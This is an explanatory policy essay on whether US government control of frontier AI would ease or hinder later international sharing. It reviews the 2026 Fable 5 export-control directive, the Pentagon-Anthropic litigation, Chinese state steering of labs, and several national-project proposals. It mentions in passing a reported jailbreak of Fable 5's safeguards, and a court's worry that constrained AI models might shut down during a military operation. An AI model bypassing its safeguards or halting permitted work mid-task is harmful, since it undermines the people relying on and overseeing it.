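# Does Nationalizing Frontier AI Make Later Internationalization Easier or Harder?

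## What would it mean to nationalize frontier AI, and how far has it gone?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In the United States, private companies build these models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several of them are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Some of their leaders expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

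Nationalizing frontier AI means giving a government the final say over it, while internationalizing it means placing it under rules, inspection or ownership that several states share. Some people want the US government to take control first and share it later. Others think that taking control would make sharing it harder. Both terms cover a wide range of arrangements, and the US government has already adopted some of the milder ones.

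### Control and ownership

The everyday meaning of nationalization, the state buying or seizing a company's shares, leaves out most of what matters for AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay written during the events of June 2026, divides the subject into custody, release, access and the right to decide. Custody is about who holds a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Release is about who decides when a model goes out and in what form, and access is about who may then use it. The right to decide is about who prevails when the company and the government disagree.

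Nationalization means that a government has gained the final say over how companies build, secure and release frontier AI. A government could have that control without owning any shares in a company, or own a tenth of the shares and still lack it. A veto alone is not enough either. A drug regulator, for example, can keep a medicine off the market but cannot tell the manufacturer which medicine to invent next.

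Most ways of giving the government the final say over frontier AI leave the companies' owners in place. The government can write conditions into contracts, set security rules for data centers, require clearances for staff, classify research, ask to see new models early, restrict who can be a customer, or direct who gets scarce chips. Soft nationalization is state control that builds up through such measures while the companies stay private. It is more likely than a takeover, at least at first, for three reasons. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic's May funding round valued that company alone at $965 billion (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Google's AI work is hard to separate from the rest of Google. And the government can get the particular things it wants from frontier AI, such as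 cyber defense and keeping the best models away from China, without also running a consumer chatbot.

The weak point of this reasoning may be that it treats AI much like any other large industry. A president who came to believe that superintelligence was near, and that a private company might lose control of it, would probably not let questions of compensation prevent a takeover. Enough soft measures may also have the same effect as a takeover, because ownership hardly matters if officials decide what a company may train, whom it may hire and who may use the result. The reply is that most politicians do not yet think about superintelligence this way, and will try lighter measures first while their views change. Events in 2026 fit this reply reasonably well, although each new measure came more abruptly than the word "soft" suggests.

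As of late 2026, the US government tests new models by agreement with the companies, runs models inside classified systems, and has forced a leading model off the market once, but it has not seized a company.

### Reporting and testing

The mildest measures let officials see what a company has built and leave the decisions with the company. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but voluntary testing continued at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department. Testing was a sensitive subject. According to The Cairo Review, Commerce published a web page announcing that Google,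 Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the voluntary tests, but soon took it down.

Trump then set up his own scheme through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures how good a model is at cyberattack and cyberdefense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and codebreaking service, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model is covered, may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The partners normally get the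 model before the public does.

The order expressly rules out reading this section as authority for mandatory licensing. It also deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered because of other dangers, such as its knowledge of pathogens. The companies partly succeeded in softening the order. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a draft that the White House rejected in May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

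Still, a voluntary scheme can bind companies more than its text suggests. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) pointed out that officials will share test results with developers only "as appropriate", with no deadline, and that a company can do little to contest a designation when both the record and the standard behind it are secret. The Cairo Review reported that several AI executives already believed the government expected early access, whether or not any rule required it. The essay describes the order as "state access without formal state control", which was fair on June 2 but soon became inaccurate.

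### Conditions on release

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to selected organizations. Three days later, the government issued a directive under export control law, which normally governs the transfer of sensitive goods and know-how to foreigners. It suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company cut off access for all its customers.

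Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there was a danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. It had looked at a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot say who was right. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a transparent and fair process, but objected that no such process existed.

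The government restored access in stages. In late June it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. Bove reported that Anthropic also promised to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers.

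Within a month of an order that disclaimed any licensing power, a cabinet secretary had used a different law to withdraw a model from the public and then restore access on conditions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quoted Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Licensing agencies give this kind of approval, and for 18 days the government had the final say over one release.

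It is less clear how much further that goes. Axios called the situation "ad hoc" and could not establish what, if anything, Anthropic had changed in the model to satisfy Commerce. One intervention that ended in under three weeks does not establish a standing power, but Lutnick's reservation means that Anthropic and its competitors now release models knowing another intervention is possible.

### Classified work and priority access

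A government can also gain control as a customer, by bringing models into secret work and then insisting on terms. The best-documented case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because it went to court and produced an agreed record. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War, and so do the court papers.)

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the US government came to use Anthropic's model Claude. Intelligence and defense agencies have used it since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had versions made for national security work, called Claude Gov. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary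 customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for instance. The policy forbade two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block forbidden uses by technical means.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. Hegseth said that if Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company from defense contracts because it could be a channel for spying or sabotage. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later remarked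 that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon's designation followed in early March.

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco on August 27, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. In Washington on September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found it reasonable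 to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic's lawyer had argued at the hearing that a customer who dislikes a product can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

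This highly public dispute shifted the final say less than the Fable 5 directive did. The designation gave the government no power over how Anthropic trains its models or when it releases them. The company kept its two limits and, by its own account, lost billions of dollars in business as a result. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have made Anthropic work on the government's terms, but he did not follow through. His less publicized memorandum of January 9, 2026, probably matters more. It required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, and any supplier that signs such a contract gives the government the final say on military use, within the law.

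The government kept using Anthropic's work despite the quarrel. The Cairo Review cited reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers embedded at the agency. Such dependence gives a government a strong reason to want guaranteed access and gives the company some bargaining power.

### Ownership and seizure

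Public ownership and outright seizure are the most extreme forms of nationalization, and the US has mostly just talked about them. In early June 2026, Trump expressed interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI companies. There is a precedent, since his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake could be the most visible step toward nationalization but one of the least important. It would give the Treasury some of the profits and perhaps a voice in the boardroom, but it need not give officials any say over a model's release.

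Seizure has appeared in a draft law. A bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn has drafted mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review took the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems about right for a few words in a draft. The essay expects Washington to resort to a takeover only if lighter controls fail or a crisis intervenes, and it describes the events that might push the government that way:

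- a model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in cyberattack or biology;
- officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand the power to override the companies;
- China achieves a breakthrough, or evidence appears that it has joined frontier models to its military in a threatening way.

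Versions of the first and third had arguably occurred by the summer of 2026, and the government responded with export controls and contract clauses. That is some evidence that it will exhaust milder measures before nationalizing, but weak evidence about what it would do after a real catastrophe.

A single national project to build AGI under government direction would go beyond all of this. People often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and officials have taken up the comparison. On the day Commerce lifted the Fable 5 controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe likened the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the analogy because the same chips are used for video games and medical imaging. The choice of analogy affects the case for nationalization, since few people think private companies should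 own atomic bombs.

### How China steers its labs

The Cairo Review prefers to call China's approach to its AI companies "state steering". The Chinese government has far more leverage over private firms than the American government does. Companies must register their models with the authorities. Officials can open cybersecurity reviews, allocate computing power, place orders, arrange partnerships with state-owned enterprises, and give "administrative guidance", which firms rarely ignore. Because the government has so many ways to get cooperation, it has less need to own the companies. Americans often assume that Beijing could nationalize its AI companies overnight, or that it has already done so in all but name. The Cairo Review calls the first belief partly true but mostly misleading, and says the second may be accurate but is incomplete.

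The Chinese government also has reasons not to take over its leading AI labs. They depend on young engineers who could work elsewhere, on open research, on paying customers, and on competition between firms in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. A takeover could drive away the engineers who make the labs valuable. Chinese policy papers emphasize recruiting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms, and a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed that private companies have a lasting place in the system. Meanwhile, the state is expanding its role in AI without taking over the labs. The agency that oversees the largest state-owned enterprises has pushed them to invest in computing power, and the country's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for government purchases of computing services, model evaluation and national monitoring.

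According to the essay, Beijing might go further if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. It might also do so if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on firms whose interests differed from the state's, or if leading labs moved their computing offshore, beyond the state's reach. Even then, the essay predicts tighter licensing, mandatory access and direct instructions before any change of ownership.

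Most of this comes from official plans and slogans. They are decent evidence of what Beijing wants but weak evidence of what happens when a Chinese lab refuses, because no Chinese lab has had a public dispute with the state like Anthropic's. That may be because the state asks for little, or because nobody dares to refuse. If nationalization means state control over decisions, China is probably closer to it than the United States, even though most of its leading labs are privately owned. The same essay finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas American agencies run American models in classified systems. Each government tends to see the other's arrangements as a military program.

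### Limits, inspectors or a shared project

Internationalization also comes in degrees, which require quite different things of the states involved. In the simplest form, governments agree not to do certain things, or to do them only after certain tests, and each enforces the agreement on its own companies. A state could join without showing anyone its models, though the others would have to take its word or rely on their own intelligence services. The Cairo Review proposes something close to this for the United States and China, with common evaluation of dangerous capabilities, notice before the release of high-risk systems, incident reports, and a channel for crises.

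An inspectorate adds an outside body with the right to check compliance. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to verify that states are not diverting material to weapons. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, cited the agency in 2026 when he suggested that the United States use its lead in AI to build a global governance system, possibly including China. For AI, states would presumably have to give inspectors access to data centers, and perhaps to the labs themselves.

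The most demanding form is a jointly owned project, in which states pool money, chips and researchers, and together build the most advanced systems and decide how to use them. Governments have done this for a space station and an experimental fusion reactor, but never for a technology that any of them regarded as decisive in war.

Which countries take part matters at least as much as the form of the arrangement. The United States could share frontier AI with Britain and Japan under any of these forms and leave its rivalry with China unchanged or make it worse. An alliance that pools its resources to stay ahead is still competing, even though its membership is international. Sharing with a rival is harder because each side must expect the other to cheat if it can, but slowing or ending a race would require it. The fullest sense of internationalization therefore includes China.

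Even the easier kind is not guaranteed. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but three days after the launch the American directive covered British citizens and all other foreign nationals. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

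### The private baseline and the two views

Whether nationalization helps or hurts depends on what would happen without it. The comparison here is with a private baseline, in which competing companies keep developing frontier AI under ordinary regulation, with published rules that apply to every firm and courts to settle disputes. The government can still require tests and, if a legislature has authorized it, block a release, but it cannot direct the work or change the terms for one company by letter. The process Anthropic asked for in its June statement would fit within this baseline.

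By that standard, the United States has moved away from the baseline in some areas but could still return to it. A statute with clear criteria would give some decisions back to the companies, while a few more episodes like June's would take more decisions away from them. The baseline also allows for internationalization, because governments can sign agreements and then bind private firms through national law.

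Those who favor nationalizing first argue that only a government can negotiate with Beijing and keep the promises it makes, and only if it controls the technology. They also argue that a national effort would protect the American lead, the time by which American AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. Washington could then offer to share the technology from a position of strength.

Opponents of nationalization expect a government project to become military and secret almost immediately. They think China would see it as a weapons program and respond with its own, and each side would find it harder to inspect and trust the other. Internationalization would then require the officials in charge of the world's most powerful technology to give part of it away, which opponents doubt they would do.

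## What do proposals for an American AGI project say about sharing power later?

Several plans published in 2024 and 2025 would have Washington take charge of frontier AI first and share it later. They cover chips, spies and the race with China at length, and sharing much more briefly. Most would give other countries some of the peaceful benefits of advanced AI. Only one works out a place for allies inside the project, and none includes a way to force the United States to keep its side of a bargain.

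### From a government project to a settlement

The best-known plan appears in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he says this was because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document. After leaving, he also founded an investment fund for AGI.

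Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly (an intelligence explosion). A country that emerged with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, and could do decades of weapons development in a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition was 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let its holder find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of a few months might be enough.

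He also thinks the United States could easily lose its lead. China can make chips that are a few generations old but good enough, and in the previous decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It lacks the best algorithms, but he thinks it could steal them because security at the American labs was so poor.

Aschenbrenner argues for government involvement partly because he doubts that any private company could keep its secrets from a determined Chinese intelligence service. Keeping them secret would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, secure workplaces, physical protection for data centers, and extensive help from American intelligence agencies. He also thinks that chief executives should not have sole command of what amounts to a weapon, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a crisis in which the facts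 changed every week.

In *The Project*, the next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes how the labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture. The labs would "voluntarily" merge their work into it, and the Pentagon would deal with them much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. That would amount to soft nationalization, since the companies could keep their shareholders. Aschenbrenner mainly presents the project as a forecast, because he thinks it is coming whether or not anyone likes it, but he also calls it the only sane option.

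A merged and well-guarded project would then protect the American lead, which would give the United States time to be cautious. With a lead of only two months, he writes, the country would race through the intelligence explosion without stopping, for fear that China was about to do the same. With a lead of two years, it could "cash in" part of it by delaying for six months to check that it could control its systems, or by moving a large share of its computing power from making them more capable to making them safe.

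The final step is a settlement in which the United States and its allies would use their lead to impose safety rules on everyone else and to stop other states from building superintelligence or the weapons it could design. He calls this a nonproliferation regime, after the arrangements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and says American military power would ultimately back it.

The last of these steps, sharing power, depends most on goodwill. A government has selfish reasons to guard its secrets, to stay ahead, and even to go slowly if it fears losing control of its own systems, but its reasons to share power once it has won are much weaker.

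### Why he calls an early treaty "fanciful"

Aschenbrenner objects to the alternative, in which the United States and China agree on safety limits before either has superintelligence, partly because of timing. He argues that governments will take the dangers seriously enough to consider a treaty only when they believe superintelligence is close. By then they will also believe that whoever comes second may never catch up, which will make a treaty hard to keep.

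Aschenbrenner's other objection is that a state could gain too much from "breakout", the arms controllers' term for abandoning a limit and rushing to build what it forbids. In a footnote, he contrasts two kinds of disarmament. The American and Soviet agreements of the 1980s cut nuclear arsenals deeply but left each side with thousands of weapons. If one side had cheated and built several hundred more, it would have gained little, because the other could still have destroyed it. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be far more fragile, because the first state to build a few in secret could dominate the rest. He thinks AI resembles the second case. If a lead of months is decisive, a secret crash program could win outright before anyone else responded. He also cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as a treaty that failed while technology was changing fast.

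This objection is serious, but it assumes a state could hide a crash program for long enough to win. That is doubtful if the largest computing cluster needs about 100 gigawatts of power, as Aschenbrenner expects, because China would have trouble hiding a hundred large power plants' worth of demand. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), a plan for a national project that draws on more than 100 interviews, reports that everyone asked agreed that the United States could not conceal such a cluster from its adversaries. Presumably its adversaries could not hide one from the United States either. But a rival that can see a data center may not know what is running inside it, and a state that cheated might not need a giant one if it had found a much more efficient algorithm. The objection is therefore weaker if superintelligence takes the enormous clusters Aschenbrenner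 predicts than if small, hidden efforts can produce it.

His own settlement does not really escape the problem of breakout either, because nothing in it would stop the United States from breaking out, though the United States would be strong enough to stop everyone else.

### What he would offer allies, other states and China

Aschenbrenner proposes different terms for different countries. Close allies would join in building superintelligence. He suggests Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members for their industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else unless both agreed. Aschenbrenner says allies would provide useful checks on how the United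 States used its power.

A clause requiring allied consent would be the strongest limit on the leader in any of these plans, but the precedent is discouraging. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that Britain and Canada mostly handed over research and some scientists to an American atomic bomb project. They had no part in its decisions, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

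A wider group of countries, including dictatorships, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, accept safety commitments, and restrict uses of AI that could also serve as weapons. Aschenbrenner models this offer on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons. He believes this is the only approach that has worked for nuclear technology. He does not say when the United States should make the offer, but it would have to come fairly early to keep other countries from starting their own projects, as he wants.

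Washington would approach China last, once it was clear that the United States "will decisively win". He argues that the Chinese government would then know it had lost and would have to negotiate, while Washington would want to avoid a standoff or a desperate attack on its data centers. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept the rules on proliferation and safety.

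It is hard to say when that moment would arrive. In the same essays, Aschenbrenner describes a year of ambiguous measurements and alarming intelligence reports, when American officials cannot be sure whether China has stolen their models. Those officials would probably want to get further ahead before declaring victory, and Chinese officials might not accept that they had lost. The longer the United States waited, the more China would have to rely on an American promise of restraint, because by Aschenbrenner's account the United States could by then disarm China.

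The settlement also falls short of full internationalization. China would accept limits and receive benefits, but the settlement doesn't provide for Chinese inspectors in American data centers or a Chinese vote on what the project does next. Aschenbrenner treats the project as inevitable, but not the sharing. He lists the international coalition as a "free variable", meaning that it is still open which countries join and on what terms.

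### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace," but his plan starts with a group of countries instead of one. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain clear military superiority, which he calls the stick. As the carrot, it would offer the benefits of powerful AI to "a wider and wider group of countries" that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the passage, in which he too compares the offer to Atoms for Peace. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off giving up the contest and taking the same deal.

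This plan doesn't require a government to run the labs. Democracies could in principle carry it out with private companies, export controls and military contracts, so it is compatible with the private baseline. People who cite Amodei in favor of an American AGI project are using his international strategy, and they don't need him to agree with them about who should own or direct the work.

Amodei's terms for outsiders are more political than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner would promise China that the United States would stay out of its affairs. Amodei would share the benefits of AI with countries that back a strategy to promote democracy. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* takes him to mean that AI would also help defeat censorship in autocracies and so democratize them. If that reading is right, the Chinese Communist Party would be giving up its AI program for a deal that might end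 its rule, and it could reasonably prefer to keep competing.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's plan is "fundamentally flawed" and would damage American security, whatever one thinks of its goals. A reviewer for Current Affairs objects to the plan's contrast between good democracies and bad autocracies, given how the current American government has used force abroad. The second objection matters more for the question of sharing. Amodei trusts the coalition to distribute benefits more and more widely because its members are democracies, and he does not describe any body that could overrule them if they stopped.

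### The commission's one-stage plan

The shortest proposal, and the one with the most official standing, comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created USCC in 2000 to advise it on how the US economic relationship with China affects national security. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November. The first of the ten recommendations they considered most important, out of 32, is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

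The commission said Congress should let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and should provide the money for them. It also said Congress should direct the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that moves defense orders ahead of a supplier's other work. Both measures would leave the companies privately owned.

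The recommendation does not mention allies, safety, or what the United States should do with AGI once it has it, and it gives no condition under which the race would end. A few lines of advice to Congress may be too short for a diplomatic strategy, but the commissioners did mention partners elsewhere. In USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the AGI proposal, they want the government to develop quantum technology either alone or "with key international partners". The introduction to the full report calls for an American-led coalition of like-minded countries to coordinate trade and investment policy. So the commissioners were willing to work with allies in general but left them out of the AGI program, whether deliberately or not.

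The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the recommendation in The Obsolete Newsletter the day it appeared, saying that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". An unproven race is a particular problem for later sharing because a program that Congress creates to beat China would need a new purpose before it could negotiate with China.

### Sharing after verification

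*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, rejects cooperation with China for now. They report that none of the national security professionals they spoke to took the idea seriously. They cite Russia's violations of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear buildup as reasons for distrust. They would consider an agreement only if the United States could verify compliance by technical means, such as tamper-proof chips that report how they are being used and that others can shut down remotely. They estimate that such chips are years away.

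Harris and Harris want the national project to help develop verification technology, such as tamper-resistant chips. They suggest that advanced AI could speed up this work, which would give the United States more diplomatic options later. This is one of the few parts of any plan in which an American project would produce something a later agreement needs. It is not a strong argument for nationalization, because the government could fund verification research without taking control of frontier AI. Their condition for sharing power is at least more concrete than Aschenbrenner's, since engineers can test whether a chip resists tampering but have no such test for whether the United States has decisively won.

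The rest of their plan would make sharing power later harder. They say that the United States has no real lead until it secures its labs, since China can steal whatever the labs discover. The project would therefore delay China's progress and protect American research before trying to move ahead. They want offensive operations against rival projects from the first day, and they accept that this could lead to escalation. The public copy blacks out many of the details. They argue that escalation is likely anyway, because a private company close to superintelligence would also provoke theft and sabotage. That may be true, but a government that is secretly sabotaging another country's data centers will find it harder to persuade that country to accept American monitoring hardware there.

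The proposal mentions allies only briefly. It recommends that the United States commit to sharing the benefits of superintelligence with them, partly to keep them on its side. It also calls for the project to commit publicly to democratic oversight, arguing that this would help the United States win support because China could not credibly match it. It treats concentrated power as a very serious danger and discusses rules that would require several people to approve major decisions. But all of these checks are American, so foreign governments would have to rely on Congress and the project's own staff to protect them.

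### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gives allies the largest role. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies to train the most advanced models. Members could include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. He compares it to the F-35 fighter program, in which the United States led and its partners got technology and contracts according to what they paid in.

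The partnership would grow in stages:

1. The members agree on a pilot project and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips.
2. They build a cluster and train one frontier model, with safety tests throughout. Members can use the model online, or licensed organizations in their countries can receive the weights under strict security.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they pay for a larger cluster and another model, and decide every year or two whether to continue.
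4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, so that private and national projects gradually join.
5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries about monitoring and verification.

Allies would therefore be part of the project from the beginning, but they would not have an equal say. Belfield thinks voting or consensus could cause gridlock, and that the United States would not accept being outvoted. He expects Washington to make the final decisions after notifying and consulting the others.

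The allies' leverage would be their ability to leave. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and other allies have cheap electricity and skilled researchers. Belfield finds a threat to start a rival project without the United States only partly credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China. The threat to leave would also be strongest at the beginning, when the project needs chips and money. It might be very weak once the partnership had built a system that could design chips and factories itself.

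Belfield rules out Chinese membership because of the risk of espionage, and calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. He suggests instead giving China an edited version of some of what the project would have to tell all its members: when it is training a model, with how much computing power and with what results. The project could perhaps also allow inspections, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear missiles. He also argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because American leaders would find it hard to involve allies and companies in such a plan secretly.

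That reassurance depends on how much of the project the allies can see. In Belfield's design, the clusters are in the United States, and American security agencies guard them and vet the staff. Allies who knew only what the US government chose to tell them could vouch for little of what the project was doing.

Belfield would also let states import the most advanced AI chips, under a separate agreement, if an international agency certified that they regulated frontier AI properly. He presents this as a possible way for China to escape American export controls, which currently offer it no such path. But in the same paper he expects the allied project to keep China away from the cutting edge. These positions are compatible only if China can have enough chips to benefit from AI but not enough to compete.

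Belfield also ranks three ways of building advanced AI. He puts the allied partnership first, private companies second and a purely national project last for avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He rates national projects best on security and the partnership least feasible. These are one researcher's judgments, with no data behind them, but by his ranking, beginning with a national project and inviting others later means starting with the arrangement most likely to alarm other countries. His proposal also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. He says the case for the partnership becomes much weaker if they don't.

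### The terms compared

| Proposal | Who leads | Who gets in, and when | What outsiders receive | What triggers sharing | What binds the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situational Awareness | The United States | Democratic allies, during the project | Peaceful benefits; promises of no attack and, for China, no interference | For China, a clear American win. For others, giving up their own projects | Nothing firm; perhaps a pact requiring allied consent to military use |
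| Amodei | A coalition of democracies | Countries that support its strategy, in widening circles | Benefits of powerful AI | Backing the promotion of democracy; for rivals, giving up the contest | Not stated |
| USCC | The United States, through contracts with companies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Harris and Harris | The United States, with private labs | No foreign members proposed | Benefits for allies; nothing yet for China or Russia | For rivals, earned trust and technology that can verify compliance | Public commitments and American oversight |
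| Belfield | The United States, with allies and companies | Allies from the pilot onward; adversaries stay out | Chips for states with certified regulation; information and possibly inspections for adversaries | Certification for chips; a late stage of the project for adversaries | Allies' ability to withdraw |

The last column is the emptiest, possibly because the proposals were mostly written to persuade Americans to start a project, and American officials are unlikely to be attracted by a plan that constrains them. The proposals could still have included limits that an outsider can observe, such as a treaty ratified before the project begins, foreign inspectors on site from the start, or a training cluster that will not run without an ally's approval. Belfield's paper describes a mechanism similar to the last of these, in which chips would start a large training run only after several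 parties had approved it cryptographically, giving each a veto. However, he proposes it to keep smuggled chips from being useful and does not apply the idea to the United States.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the events of 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to become somber in 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way by "late 26/27/28". December 2026 is near the beginning of that window, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. Soon after the essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected that their timeline for AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's expectations about AI's abilities have held up well so far.

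His political forecast has come partly true. He predicted that frightening demonstrations, possibly of autonomous hacking, would push the national security agencies to get heavily involved, though not necessarily as owners. The measures of 2026, from classified testing to the export controls on Fable 5, gave the government more control without ownership.

The proposed project has not started. The leading labs have not merged, their researchers have not moved to a secret site, and Congress has not created the program that the USCC asked for. The Pentagon's relationship with the labs has not been much like its relationship with Boeing either. It blacklisted Anthropic, which conflicts with the goal of gathering the country's best researchers into one effort.

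The proposed coalition of democracies is even further from being realized. The June directive made no exception for citizens of the allied countries that Aschenbrenner and Belfield would bring into the work. The directive was short-lived, so it is weak evidence of how a planned project would treat allies, but it suggests that the government's first concern under pressure was to keep the technology at home.

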